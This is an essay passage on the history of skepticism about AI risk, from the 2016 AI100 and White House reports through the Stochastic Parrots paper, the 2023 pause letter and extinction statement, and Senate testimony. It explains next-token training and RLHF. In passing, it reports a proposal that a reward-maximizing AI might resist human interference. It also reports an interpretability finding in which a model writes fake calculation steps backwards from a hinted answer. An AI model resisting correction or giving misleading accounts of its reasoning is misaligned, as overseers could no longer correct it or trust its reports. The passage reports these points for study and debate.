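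The finding covered the next 15 years and was limited by the word "imminent," which journalists sometimes left out. Digital Trends, for example, ran the headline *Stanford study concludes next generation of robots won't try to kill us*, which presented the finding as a reassurance about how robots would behave.

### The White House report

The White House science office was studying AI at the same time. It held public workshops and asked for comments in June 2016. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies how to control advanced AI, reprinted extracts from the replies, including its own, in *White House submissions and report on AI safety* (2016).

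Several replies contained deflationary arguments. The US Chamber of Commerce wrote that fears of rogue AI rest on the idea that machines can obtain sentience, and so "fundamentally misunderstand what Artificial Intelligence is". The Niskanen Center, a think tank, wrote that doomsday scenarios belonged in science fiction and high-school debate clubs. In support, it cited the saying, doubtfully credited to John McCarthy, that nobody calls it AI once it works. The AI group of the Association for Computing Machinery thought superintelligence was decades away and might never come.

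AAAI told the White House that most AI researchers were skeptical about superintelligence as Bostrom described it. Yet three quarters of the Fellows who had answered Etzioni's question a few months earlier expected superintelligence eventually. The association also asked for research on AI safety and warned that automated systems could act faster and on a broader scale than people could monitor. Its response endorsed much of Wiener's argument without mentioning him.

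On October 12 the government published the National Science and Technology Council's *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016). The council concluded that long-term worries about superintelligent general AI "should have little impact on current policy". It defined general AI as a system at least as capable as a person across the full range of cognitive tasks. It thought the right policies for the near and medium term would be almost identical whether or not the fears were justified. It said the government should deal with existing problems of safety, security and privacy, and fund some research on longer-term ones. The council thought the possibility of harmful superintelligence deserved some attention but should not be "the main driver of public policy for AI".

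The council supported its view of the timing with "the current consensus of the private-sector expert community" that general AI was at least decades away, but it cited no survey. In a footnote to that sentence, it gave a range of expert opinion from 2030 to centuries from now, which is not a consensus. The same footnote gave Herbert Simon's failed chess forecast as a reason for caution about optimistic dates.

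Sixteen pages later the council did cite a survey, by Müller and Bostrom. Half of the respondents thought general AI at least 50 percent likely by 2040. The 2040 figure covered everyone surveyed, including people at a conference devoted to general AI. Among the most-cited researchers, the corresponding year was 2050. Even so, the survey is hard to reconcile with the council's cover letter, which called human-level AI "very unlikely" within 20 years (by 2036). The council also cited a review that found technology forecasts looking more than ten years ahead were rarely better than a coin flip.

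Practitioners' views clearly reached the officials, who cited AI100 and attributed their estimate of when general AI would arrive to private-sector experts. It is less clear that these views changed the outcome. If the same policies made sense whether or not the engineers were right, the council would have recommended them without their reassurance. MIRI would hardly have called the result "very promising" if it had flatly dismissed the risk. President Obama, in remarks to Wired that MIRI quotes, thought it prudent to look for benchmarks that would show general intelligence was approaching. He expected later generations to see it coming over decades and "figure it out".

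The claim that the policies would be the same is open to doubt. Bostrom's institute had told the White House that a system maximizing its future reward might have an incentive to resist human interference, and it proposed research on how to remove that incentive. Work on privacy or biased data would not show how to do this. The council's general support for long-term research could have covered such work, but a new administration took office three months later.

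### How much warning preparation needs

When to start preparing for a distant danger depends on how far away it is and how long preparation takes. The council did not estimate how long safety work would take, but it noted that major advances in computer science had taken 15 years or more to go from the laboratory to industrial maturity. If safety work also took 15 years, people preparing for human-level AI in 2040 could have waited until 2025, which supports Ng's view. Preparing for 2030, the earliest date in the council's footnote, would have meant starting in 2015.

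Nobody knew which date was right, and technologies sometimes arrive early. Dafoe and Russell recalled that on September 11, 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed extracting energy from atoms as "moonshine", and that Leo Szilard conceived the nuclear chain reaction less than a day later. The first atomic bombs followed within 12 years. This example shows only that experts can be badly wrong, since many other technologies never arrived.

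Starting research early was also cheap. Musk's gift was less than 1 percent of the roughly $1.1 billion the US government spent on unclassified AI research in 2015. Ng complained that fears of killer AI were already leading policy makers to "misallocate resources to address a phantom", but he gave no example.

Ng's doubt that anyone could do useful work so early deserves more weight. Researchers who don't know what a dangerous system will look like may solve the wrong problem, and MIRI's program on the mathematics of idealized agents is hard to connect with how companies train models today. Other early work proved useful. In 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind trained programs from people's judgments of which behavior was better, partly to avoid writing down a goal exactly. Companies later used this method to turn language models into chatbots. The method's later use shows that some research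 could start before the systems existed, though it has not solved the control problem.

The possibility that superintelligence is far off is a stronger argument against early regulation. Rules written in 2016 for superintelligent machines would probably have been a poor fit for language models, and MIRI itself advised against broad regulatory intervention at the time.

The forecasts of 2016 have held up better than the reasoning behind them. None of the Fellows in Etzioni's poll expected superintelligence within ten years, and they were right, since no AI system meets Bostrom's definition in 2026. The council's 20-year forecast runs until 2036. But the AI100 panel had assumed that each application would need "years of focused research and a careful, unique construction", and by 2026 the same language model could write software, translate and work on unsolved mathematics.

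The panel expected people to concentrate on tasks that machines did less well, such as complex reasoning and creative expression. It also expected autonomous transportation to be commonplace soon, but driverless taxis still serve only some cities. Like Wiener in 1952, it overestimated machines at physical tasks and underestimated them at desk work. A notice on Stanford HAI's *Inside the AI Index* (2026) summarizes the third AI100 report, published in November 2026, as describing a technology that "has outrun both expectations and governance".

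The White House had asked researchers how the government could tell that general AI was approaching. One suggested sign was a single method that handled problems which had previously needed several. Another was a system that, after learning to translate English into Spanish, could quickly learn to translate Chinese into French or write Russian poetry. Language models have shown both signs. A third sign, a robot as good as a person at all routine housecleaning, has not appeared. The council sensibly recommended that officials watch for such milestones, but the first two arrived well within the 20 years in which it thought general AI very unlikely.

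In 2020 Etzioni proposed his own list of warning signs, which gave other people a way to check his skepticism. *New article from Oren Etzioni*, a forum post, summarizes them: programs that formulate their own learning problems, fully self-driving cars, AI doctors and limited versions of the Turing test, such as Winograd schemas, in which a program must work out what a pronoun refers to. Language models have since largely mastered Winograd schemas, while AI doctors and self-driving cars work within limits.

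### Skepticism as a political tool

In 2018 Seth Baum, who studies global catastrophic risks, asked whether skepticism about superintelligence could serve political ends. He distinguished intellectual skepticism, which aims at a better understanding, from politicized skepticism, which aims at some other outcome. His model for the second kind was the tobacco industry, which from the 1950s spread doubt about the link between smoking and cancer to avoid regulation. Fossil-fuel companies later did the same with global warming.

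Baum found only hints of this in AI. Some academics seemed to be protecting their field's reputation and funding, because they remembered the AI winters or had heard about them. Executives such as Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook had a commercial reason to present software as harmless. But skeptics were not running advertising campaigns and, apart from the comparison with Trump, rarely attacked their opponents personally. Baum also allowed that the skeptics might be right, and that companies might profess concern about superintelligence to look responsible and avoid regulation.

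The record of 2014 to 2016 mostly supports his caution. Ng worked for a company with a stake in AI, and in 2024 he opposed a California bill on AI safety. But he also warned that the technology he worked on would destroy jobs, which suggests he was not simply promoting it. Etzioni ran a nonprofit. The Chamber of Commerce fits the political description better because it represents businesses that regulation would affect, but its motive is still an inference.

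In *AI Risk Skepticism* (2021), the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy extends the comparison with other kinds of scientific skepticism and looks for ways to reduce skepticism about AI risk among AI researchers. This assumes that the skeptics are wrong. The evidence that smoking causes cancer was overwhelming, but the evidence on superintelligence in 2016 consisted of arguments and small polls, so doubt alone is a poor sign of bad faith.

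Baum's more troubling point was that the people who understand AI best are often those who build it, and restrictions on the technology would affect them directly. He compared relying on them to leaving the study of tobacco and cancer to the agronomists who grow the crop. The AI100 panel had recognized part of this problem. It warned that officials without enough training "may simply take the word of industry technologists" when they approve a sensitive use of AI, and it recommended that governments at every level acquire expertise.

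## “Stochastic parrots” and the open letters of 2023

Andrew Ng and Oren Etzioni played down the dangers of AI while they helped to build it, but the best-known deflationary phrase about language models came from people who wanted companies to stop making the models ever larger. In 2021 four researchers called a language model "a stochastic parrot" because it combines pieces of language according to probabilities ("stochastic" means random) without regard to what they mean. They intended the phrase as a warning, but in 2023, when prominent scientists said that AI might cause human extinction, many people repeated the phrase as a reason not to worry. Whether it supports that conclusion depends partly on what a language model computes and what its developers train it to do.

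### How developers train a language model

Software first cuts a text into tokens. For OpenAI's model GPT-4, to take an example from *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, "metaphysics" becomes "met", "aph" and "ysics". The network represents each token as a list of numbers and repeatedly updates each list using the tokens before it, a process called self-attention. Its numbers for "it", for example, come to reflect the noun that "it" refers to. From the final numbers the network calculates a score for every token in its vocabulary, and a formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

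probability of a token = e^(its score) ÷ the sum of e^(score) over all tokens

Suppose the text is "The cat is on the" and, to keep the arithmetic short, the vocabulary has only four tokens. During training, the software has access to the token that came next in the original text. It measures the model's error, called the loss, as −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to that token.

| Next token | Score | Probability | Loss if the text continues this way |
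|---|---|---|---|
| mat | 2.0 | 62% | 0.48 |
| floor | 1.0 | 23% | 1.48 |
| roof | 0.5 | 14% | 1.98 |
| moon | −2.0 | 1% | 4.48 |

If the text continues with "roof", an algorithm makes a tiny change to the network's parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it, so that the score for "roof" rises and the other scores fall. The score for "mat" falls most, because it had the highest probability. The parameters start out random. With a realistic vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, random guessing gives a loss of about 10.8. Developers repeat the adjustment billions of times to reduce the loss.

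The loss depends only on the probability the network assigns to the correct next token, not on how the network arrived at it. A network that has memorized the line "17 × 24 = 408" will predict it correctly, and so will a network that has learned to multiply. If a multiplication problem does not appear in the training text, only the network that can multiply will reliably get it right. So the training objective alone does not show whether a model has memorized an answer or calculated it.

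A model trained only in this way continues any text plausibly, whether or not the result is true or useful. Developers therefore usually train it further, often by reinforcement learning from human feedback. In this method, people rank several responses to the same prompt. Developers use the rankings to train a reward model, a separate network that scores responses, and then adjust the language model so that its responses score higher.

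In the extra training, developers optimize the model for a higher average reward rather than for matching an original text. Suppose someone asks for the capital of Australia. The model continues with more quiz questions 80 percent of the time, because such questions often come in lists, and answers "Canberra" 20 percent of the time. If the reward model scores the list at 0.1 and the answer at 0.9, the average reward is 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.26. Training that reverses the two proportions raises the average to 0.74.

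More recently, companies have also used automatic checks as rewards, such as whether a program passes its tests. "It only predicts the next word" therefore describes a current model's output accurately but leaves out part of its training. The reward is also the kind of definite objective that worried Norbert Wiener. If raters prefer confident answers to correct ones, for example, the training will favor confident answers.

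### The paper of 2021

The phrase came from a conference paper by the linguist Emily Bender, the doctoral student Angelina McMillan-Major, and the computer scientists Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, who together led Google's ethical AI team. According to Science for the People's *Stochastic Parrots*, Google fired Gebru nine days before the conference accepted the paper, after she refused to take her name off it. Google said she had resigned. In February 2021 Google also fired Mitchell, who appears on the paper as "Shmargaret Shmitchell".

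Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021) began *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* with the growing size of language models. Google's BERT had 340 million parameters in 2019, and by 2021 another Google model had 1.57 trillion, more than 4,600 times as many. A single training run of a basic version of BERT took about as much energy as a flight across America. An automated search for a better model design emitted an estimated 284 tons of carbon dioxide, compared with about 5 tons a year for the average person. They pointed out that people in countries such as the Maldives and Sudan would suffer first from climate change, while companies were building the models mainly for English.

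"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" also raised concerns about training text. OpenAI collected the data for GPT-2 from pages linked on Reddit, where 67 percent of American users were men and 64 percent were between 18 and 29. For another dataset, developers discarded every page containing any of about 400 "bad" words, which also removed pages by LGBTQ people who use some of those words for themselves. Bender and colleagues recommended that developers collect only as much text as they could afford to document.

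"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" then argued that the models do not understand language. A language pairs forms, such as sounds or written words, with meanings, and the training text contains only the forms. Bender and the linguist Alexander Koller had illustrated this in 2020 with a thought experiment. Two people on separate islands talk by telegraph, and a clever octopus taps the undersea cable. After learning the patterns of their messages, it cuts the cable and answers one of them in the other's place. It manages small talk, but when that person asks how to fend off an angry bear with some sticks, the octopus cannot help because it does not know what bears or sticks are. Elizabeth Weil later made what people called "the octopus paper" a centerpiece of her New York magazine profile of Bender.

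Bender and colleagues also explained why people fail to notice the gap. To make sense of a message, people automatically picture who wrote it, what that person knows and what they meant, even when the text has no writer. Coherence is therefore "in the eye of the beholder". In one example, when asked who led the Russian mercenary group Wagner, the model GPT-3 produced a fluent biography of Dmitry Utkin that included the false claim that he had sat in the Russian parliament since 2016.

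Most of the harms they described arise because readers trust fluent text that nobody is accountable for. In one example, Israeli police arrested a Palestinian man after software translated his "good morning" as "attack them". Extremists could fill message boards with invented supporters to attract recruits. The models would also repeat the prejudices in their training text. The paper ended by calling work on synthetic human behavior "a bright line in ethical AI development", where developers must understand the effects in advance.

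### From warning to slogan

Researchers had cited the paper more than 8,000 times by 2025, when Bender, Costello and colleagues discussed the metaphor's history in a journal interview. Outside universities, people used the phrase without the argument. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, tweeted in 2022, "I am a stochastic parrot and so r u". Bender reads this as an attempt to defuse the criticism by suggesting that people work much as language models do. She replies that people have always compared the brain to the technology of their day, including hydraulic machinery, a piano and telephone wiring, so the comparison with computers may also be temporary.

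Mitchell (2026), in *No, “AI” is not a Stochastic Parrot 🦜*, wrote that “stochastic parrot” was originally meant to name an error of logic, in which people associate fluent language with intelligence and so conclude that a fluent model is intelligent. On this reading, the phrase is a criticism of inferring intelligence from fluency, and a model could still have abilities that people establish by other means.

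The slogan "stochastic parrots" conveys the paper's claim about the models but omits what the paper said about readers and harms. Many people who repeat it reason that a system that only predicts text cannot understand or plan, and so cannot be dangerous. Bender and colleagues also claimed that the models lack understanding, but they thought this made the models more dangerous, because people would trust text produced without understanding.

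### Does predicting text rule out planning?

Without a further premise, the reasoning behind the slogan commits what Millière and Buckner call the Redescription Fallacy. In *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, they compare it to arguing that a piano cannot produce harmony because it is only a collection of hammers striking strings. The same reasoning would show that brains cannot think because they are only collections of neurons firing.

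Bender and colleagues avoided the simplest form of this fallacy by adding the premise that nobody can learn meaning from form alone. But they also wrote that generated text is not grounded in "any model of the world" and could not be, given the training data. Researchers can test this claim, since it concerns what training can produce inside a network.

In 2021 there was good evidence that models took shortcuts. BERT had scored 77 percent on a test of understanding arguments, close to the score of untrained people, but it fell to the level of guessing once researchers removed words that happened to give away the answers. Millière and Buckner describe contrary evidence from SCAN, which tests whether a network that has learned commands such as "jump twice" can follow new combinations of them. Early networks did badly, which fitted an old argument that such systems could not recombine what they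 learned. Later ones scored well or perfectly, though researchers had often adjusted the networks' design or training data first.

In 2022 Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small network to predict moves in the board game Othello, using only lists of moves and never showing it a board or the rules. It learned to predict legal moves almost perfectly, and the researchers could read the contents of each square from its internal activity. When they changed that activity to represent a different position, the network predicted moves that were legal in the new position, which showed that it was using a model of the board it had built from form alone.

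Othello was a favorable case because it has only 64 squares and a few fixed rules. In 2024 Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained a network on directions for taxi rides in New York. It gave valid directions almost every time, but when they closed 1 percent of the streets, its accuracy fell to 67 percent. The map they reconstructed from its predictions included streets that do not exist. A network can therefore predict well without an accurate model of its subject, and tests on ordinary cases may not reveal this.

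The best evidence from a commercial product came in March 2025, when Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues published *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, a study of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model made by their employer, Anthropic. They built a stand-in for the model from parts that are easier to interpret, and traced how those parts affected its output. In one test they asked for a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". Parts associated with the word "rabbit" became active before the model began the second line, which then ended in "rabbit". When they suppressed those parts, the model wrote a different line ending in "habit". When they inserted "green", it wrote a line that led up to "green" and did not rhyme.

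The researchers had expected the model to write word by word and look for a rhyme only at the end. It did produce one token at a time, as the deflationary description implies, but it chose earlier tokens partly to suit a later one. Anthropic also reported that some of the same parts of the model, associated with largeness, became active when people asked for the opposite of "small" in different languages. The proportion of parts shared between languages was more than twice as large in Claude 3.5 Haiku as in a smaller model. This overlap is hard to reconcile with the description of a model as haphazardly stitching forms together, because words for "large" often have completely different forms in different languages.

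The same ability can mislead people. When the researchers gave the model a hard mathematics problem and a wrong hint about the answer, it sometimes worked backwards from the hinted number, writing steps that only looked like a calculation. A reader's comment on *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* described this as a special case of planning ahead, since the model fixes the end point and then fills in steps that lead to it.

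Deflationists point out that Anthropic was studying its own product, and that its method gave satisfying results for only about a quarter of the prompts the researchers tried. Outside researchers have since proposed much simpler techniques for detecting such planning and applied them to rhymes and question answering (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, *What's the plan?*, 2026).

Another reply concerns the word "planning". In *We Need to Talk About How We Talk About 'AI'*, Bender and Inie (2026) object to describing these systems in human terms, even to saying that they make "mistakes", because such language hides how they differ from people. On this view, "planning" also makes a model seem too human. The objection is reasonable, but the experiment can be described without the word. The model's internal activity represented a later word and shaped the words before it. Bender can also accept the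 Othello result, since representing a board does not give a network anything to communicate. But if she accepts such results, a model's lack of meaning in her sense no longer implies that it cannot pursue a goal.

It is less clear how much this matters for risk, because preparing a rhyme one line ahead is far from pursuing an objective for months. The experiments refute the claim that a next-token predictor cannot plan at all, but they do not show how far ahead such systems can plan or for what purposes.

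### The pause letter

OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022 and GPT-4 in March 2023. Two weeks after GPT-4's release, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter that called on all laboratories to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The letter asked, among other questions, whether people should risk "loss of control of our civilization" (Daily Nous, *A Petition to Pause Training of AI Systems*, 2023). More than 2,000 people signed it within three days, including Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, and Elon Musk.

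Some of the letter's signatures were forged, according to PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development*, including those of the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, and of Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, who thought such fears were misplaced. The Musk Foundation had been the institute's largest listed donor in 2021. In *The hypocritical call to pause giant AI*, Diomidis Spinellis, a professor of software engineering, accepted that the risks were real but called the letter hypocritical, because a pause would give OpenAI's competitors time to catch up and some signatories worked for those competitors.

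The letter also cited the parrots paper in support. Mitchell told Reuters (*AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*) that the letter's priorities suited the institute's supporters, and that ignoring present harms was "a privilege that some of us don't have". On March 31 all four researchers replied in *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots on the “AI pause” letter* (Gebru, Bender and colleagues, 2023). They agreed with some of the letter's recommendations, such as watermarks on synthetic media, but thought that "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed these. They traced the concern with hypothetical risks to longtermism, the view that people today should give great weight to the far future, and called longtermism a dangerous ideology.

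They said the letter ignored the exploitation of workers, the theft of data, the spread of synthetic media and the concentration of power in a few hands. They wanted the law to make companies disclose their training data and answer for what their products generate. "Accountability properly lies not with the artifacts but with their builders," they wrote. Arthur Samuel had made a similar point to Wiener in 1960, when he attributed a machine's intentions to its programmer.

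The two groups agreed more than their tone suggests. Both wanted regulation and said that unelected technology executives should not make these decisions. Gebru and colleagues overstated their case when they wrote that the letter addressed none of the present harms, since the letter warned of machines flooding the public with propaganda and asked for ways to identify synthetic media. They were right that it did not mention data workers. They also argued that the race to build larger systems is a choice companies make for profit, and that law can change it. That argument does not depend on any view of what the models can do.

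No laboratory announced a pause, and Musk launched his own AI company, xAI, that July. The critics do not deserve credit for this outcome, because OpenAI and its competitors had ample commercial reasons to continue, and no government had proposed to stop them.

### Hinton's change of mind

On May 1, 2023, The New York Times reported that Geoffrey Hinton, who had helped develop the methods by which neural networks learn, had left Google to speak freely about the dangers of AI. He said he had expected machines to surpass people in 30 to 50 years or more, but no longer believed it was so far off.

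Hinton said that the brain has about 100 trillion connections and the largest language models had perhaps one trillion, yet GPT-4 knew hundreds of times more facts than any one person. He inferred that artificial networks might have the better way of learning. He added that many copies of a model can learn from different data and then combine their parameters, so that every copy gains what each has learned, while people can pass on knowledge only slowly, through language.

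The comparison of connections is loose because nobody knows how many parameters are equivalent to one connection in the brain. The argument about copies is stronger because it relies on an ordinary property of software. Hinton knew as well as anyone that the models predict tokens, so an engineer can understand the mechanism without reaching a deflationary conclusion.

Some critics attacked Hinton's motives. VentureBeat's *AI doom, AI boom and the possible destruction of humanity* described him as leaving Google for a "doom tour". Meredith Whittaker, who left Google in 2019 after organizing protests there and now runs the foundation behind the messaging app Signal, called it an "autumn-years redemption tour". She complained that he had not supported Gebru and Mitchell when they took risks to criticize the same companies. Her complaint has no bearing on whether his forecast is right. Hinton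 has since put the chance that AI will cause human extinction at 10 to 20 percent. That estimate prompted *Does AI pose an existential risk?* (Snoswell, Shafiabady and colleagues, 2025), in which five experts give their own answers.

### The extinction statement and its critics

On May 30 the Center for AI Safety, a research group in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement that called for treating "the risk of extinction from AI" as a global priority, like pandemics and nuclear war. Goudarzi (2023) reported that more than 350 people had signed it, including Hinton, Altman and Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind. The statement gave no reasons and proposed no policy, so people who disagreed on both could sign it.

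Many replies rejected the premise that the systems were capable enough to worry about. Thomas Dietterich, a pioneer of machine learning, told VentureBeat that most AI researchers outside deep learning thought industry and the press were "wildly over-reacting" to the models' fluency. But he considered cyberattacks the greatest danger from computers and expected more knowledgeable programs to make them worse.

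Others objected to giving extinction risk priority. Sara Hooker, who led the research nonprofit Cohere for AI, wanted more attention for models that millions of people already used. Mark Riedl of the Georgia Institute of Technology accepted some concern about extinction, though he had seen no evidence he found highly credible. He argued that research money and attention are limited, even if worry is not, and that warnings of catastrophe drowned out people who were already suffering harm. Bender and Gebru rejected both the claim that AI posed an extinction risk and the priority given to it.

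Andrew Ng's reply doesn't fit neatly into either group. In *Existential Risk?* he listed bias, inaccurate output, lost jobs and concentrated power as real problems, but wrote, "I don't understand how it can lead to human extinction." He thought the new fears resembled earlier panics over novels, elevators and cars, though a list of only groundless fears can make any caution look foolish. To his credit, he also felt obliged to make sure he understood the risk, and said he would consult people who took it seriously.

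Ng did so, and after talking to Hinton that June he wrote that they both thought AI models understand the world. In August he cited the Othello experiment as one reason for this view. He had abandoned the claim that the models are mere parrots, but he still did not see how AI could cause human extinction.

Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a research leader at Google, held a similar combination of views. He and three academics argued against the extinction scenario in Noema's *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, and a few months later he argued in the same magazine that artificial general intelligence had already arrived. Both men show that someone can be optimistic about what AI can do and skeptical about catastrophe. Defenders of the extinction statement therefore have to argue that the models are dangerous, not just capable.

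Critics also questioned the signatories' interests. Yacine Jernite, a researcher at the AI company Hugging Face, said that talk of existential risk helps companies argue that they should write the rules. Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna argue in their 2025 book *The AI Con* that predictions of doom are another way to talk up the technology, according to a review in Inside Story. Commercial interests may explain why some executives signed, but they do not explain why Hinton, who gave up his job, or the many academics with nothing to sell did. Dietterich observed that groups warning of extinction raise money by convincing donors of the danger, and that researchers like him raise theirs by promising benefits. Since both sides have financial interests, those interests are a poor guide to who is right.

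### Press coverage and the political agenda

Critics of the statement said it dominated the news. Riedl complained that the press often reported existential threats "as fact". Gebru compared the constant warnings to a cyberattack that overwhelms a website with traffic. Hooker thought the coverage had its priorities backwards, since extinction had been a "fringe topic" at a major machine-learning conference that month. These were impressions from people who had not counted articles and who thought the press was neglecting their own work.

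Reuters and PC Gamer also headlined their reports on the pause letter with the objections of researchers it cited. Journalists had covered the parrots paper before its full text was public. Bender's page *Stochastic Parrots* lists articles from December 2020, including one whose headline describes the paper as the one that "forced Timnit Gebru out of Google". Much of the early interest was therefore in Google's treatment of an employee, so the coverage is weak evidence that the paper's argument persuaded people.

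Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi (2025) tested part of the complaint by showing 10,800 people headlines about AI in three survey experiments. The headlines described catastrophic risks, immediate harms or benefits. Headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present harms, which concerned them more throughout. This counts against the idea that the public has a fixed amount of worry. But Riedl's argument was about money and government attention, which a survey of readers cannot measure.

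Governments adopted parts of both agendas. After the extinction statement, Britain's prime minister, Rishi Sunak, assured the public that his government was looking at the matter carefully, and in November he hosted an international summit on the safety of the most advanced AI. The statement may have influenced him, though he had discussed the risks with the companies' chief executives before it appeared. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to report safety tests of the most powerful models, and also dealt with discrimination and privacy. The EU's AI Act of 2024 requires developers to publish summaries of their training data and to mark synthetic media, much as Gebru and colleagues had wanted. But the European Commission had proposed the law in April 2021, so neither letter can fully account for it.

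The clearest effect was on relations between researchers. Those who studied bias and labor and those who studied loss of control had often wanted the same things, such as outside scrutiny of companies, but after 2023 many treated each other as opponents. In 2024 Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres published an account that traced the pursuit of general AI, through longtermism and several related movements, to twentieth-century eugenics. Even if that history is accurate, the origin of an argument does not show whether it is sound, and such an accusation makes cooperation difficult.

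### The critics in 2026

Bender has kept her position. In her encyclopedia article she calls AI a "parlor trick" that depends on people's habit of imagining a mind behind fluent text. She also argues there that the systems sold as AI are separate and built for particular purposes, which is true of programs that predict protein shapes but not of today's general-purpose language models. She told the Kurdish outlet Gulan (2026) that companies in rich countries profit while poorer countries supply underpaid data work and mined metals.

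Gebru now mainly criticizes the power of AI companies. In the podcast episode *The real danger of AI (w/ Timnit Gebru)*, Duran (2026) asks whether the story of a godlike and possibly fatal superintelligence is a marketing scheme for seizing resources. Gebru thinks the companies do not really need their vast data centers.

Some people who share these concerns have come to doubt that deflation is a good way to express them. In *Deflating “Hype” Won’t Save Us*, Hagen Blix and Glimmer point to lost jobs and to people who lost their visas because AI tools flagged their speech. They consider calling the technology a con or a bubble "dangerously inadequate". Their argument also bears on the priority claim, because a critic who says the systems do not work has trouble explaining how they could replace workers.

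Eryk Salvaggio, an artist and writer, has defended the original paper. In *🎯🦜* (2026), he reads its key passage closely because the analogy has become "increasingly contested". But in *On Flocks*, a post on his newsletter Cybernetic Forests, he said he was "stepping back" from the parrot as a description of agentic systems, in which several models work together and act through software, and proposed "stochastic flocks" instead. The parrot metaphor fits a chatbot, whose harm mostly depends on someone believing its text, better than an agent that can delete a company's files.

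## Expert testimony to the US Senate and the House of Lords, 2023 to 2024

After the open letters of 2023, lawmakers in Washington and London asked experts whether advanced AI was dangerous. On July 25 a subcommittee of the US Senate Judiciary Committee heard Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, who had all signed the statement on extinction. On September 19 the Senate Intelligence Committee heard Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist. LeCun and Bengio had shared the 2018 Turing Award with Geoffrey Hinton for their work on neural networks, so ignorance of how the systems work can't explain their disagreement.

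### What the witnesses told the senators

Bengio (2023), in *Written Testimony of Professor Yoshua Bengio*, focused on how governments could reduce the danger. Russell (2023), in *Stuart Russell Testifies on AI Regulation at U.S. Senate Hearing*, stressed that engineers do not understand the systems they train. The transcript of the July hearing, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024), includes Amodei's spoken evidence. LeCun (2023), in *Testimony of Yann LeCun*, mainly defended the open sharing of AI models. He explained his technical views under questioning, as recorded in the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Advancing Intelligence in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (2024).

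| Witness | Present systems | Future systems | Policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bengio | Can pass for a person in a text chat but lack parts of reasoning; none is demonstrably safe | Human-level AI within a few years to two decades, then a possible loss of control | Licenses, independent audits, a treaty, and as much spending on safety as on capability |
| Russell | Opaque text predictors that may have absorbed goals from human writing | General AI after several breakthroughs that nobody can date | A federal agency, licenses, a kill switch, and recall of systems that break basic rules |
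| Amodei | Can supply some missing steps in making a biological weapon, unreliably | Could supply all the steps in two to three years, and act autonomously perhaps not much later | Safety tests before release, money for the science of testing, and a secure chip supply |
| LeCun | Fluent, but unreliable and unable to plan | Human-level AI perhaps in a decade or two, easier to control than today's models | Common standards and voluntary commitments, with no ban on open models |

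The witnesses described existing language models in similar terms. Bengio said that he and LeCun agreed that AI still lacked parts of reasoning. Russell compared a model's output to a page from a book, which nobody considers intelligent, since a person wrote the words. He thought models were somewhere between the page and a person, but that nobody knew where. LeCun's guess that human-level AI was a decade or two away also fell within Bengio's range. The alarmed witnesses and the reassuring one therefore did not divide over the deflationary account of language models, but over whether people would control later systems and who should have access to them.

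At the Senate Intelligence Committee, witnesses mostly used deflationary remarks to argue for caution. Benjamin Jensen, a military scholar who testified beside LeCun, wanted intelligence analysts to learn that a language model only predicts how to finish a sentence. "There's no magic there," he said. He feared that analysts who didn't understand this would use the models to confirm what they already believed. LeCun advised against using language models for defense because they could only retrieve and adapt plans they had seen in training. Jensen replied that retrieving knowledge was already useful in military planning. Fourteen months later Meta, LeCun's employer, opened its Llama models to US defense agencies and their contractors.

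Some of the evidence is now out of date. Russell told senators that language models could not reliably add long numbers, and that nobody had any idea how they could match an achievement like detecting gravitational waves. By 2026 a language model had helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, and models regularly planned and finished software tasks that take a skilled person a day. LeCun was more accurate about physical work. He pointed out that a child quickly learns to clear the table and fill the dishwasher, and household robots that can do this reliably are still rare. But he told senators that there were no self-driving cars, when driverless taxis already carried paying passengers in San Francisco and Phoenix.

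Amodei had made the most specific forecast. In May 2025 Anthropic added stricter safeguards to a new model because it could no longer rule out that the model would help novices make biological weapons. This partly supports his warning, but Anthropic was judging its own product and had not shown that the danger existed.

### LeCun's technical argument

The terms "world model" and "common sense", which LeCun did not use before the committee, are central to the case he has made elsewhere, most fully in his 2022 paper *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*. A world model is an internal simulation that predicts what will happen next, including the results of a particular action. Someone who sees a glass slide toward the edge of a table knows it will fall. LeCun thinks common sense consists largely of such predictions, which children and animals learn by watching the world. Text leaves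 out most of this knowledge because writers assume their readers have it.

In 2024 he supported this with an estimate of how much data a child receives. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, or 58 million seconds. If the eyes send the brain about 20 million bytes a second, the total is about 10¹⁵ bytes, roughly 50 times the text used to train the largest language models of the time. The estimate shows that people have a rich source of information besides language. But much of what the eyes send is repetitive, and people born blind also acquire common sense, so the number of bytes is a poor measure of how much a learner can know.

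LeCun also argues that a model which writes one token after another will drift into error. If each token has a chance e of taking the answer off course, the chance that an answer of n tokens stays correct is

(1 − e)ⁿ

If each token has a 1 percent chance of being wrong, a 100-token answer stays correct 37 percent of the time, and a 1,000-token answer almost never does. This calculation assumes that errors are independent and that a model cannot recover from one. Models that check and revise their work can recover from errors, which helps explain why they can now complete tasks that require many thousands of tokens.

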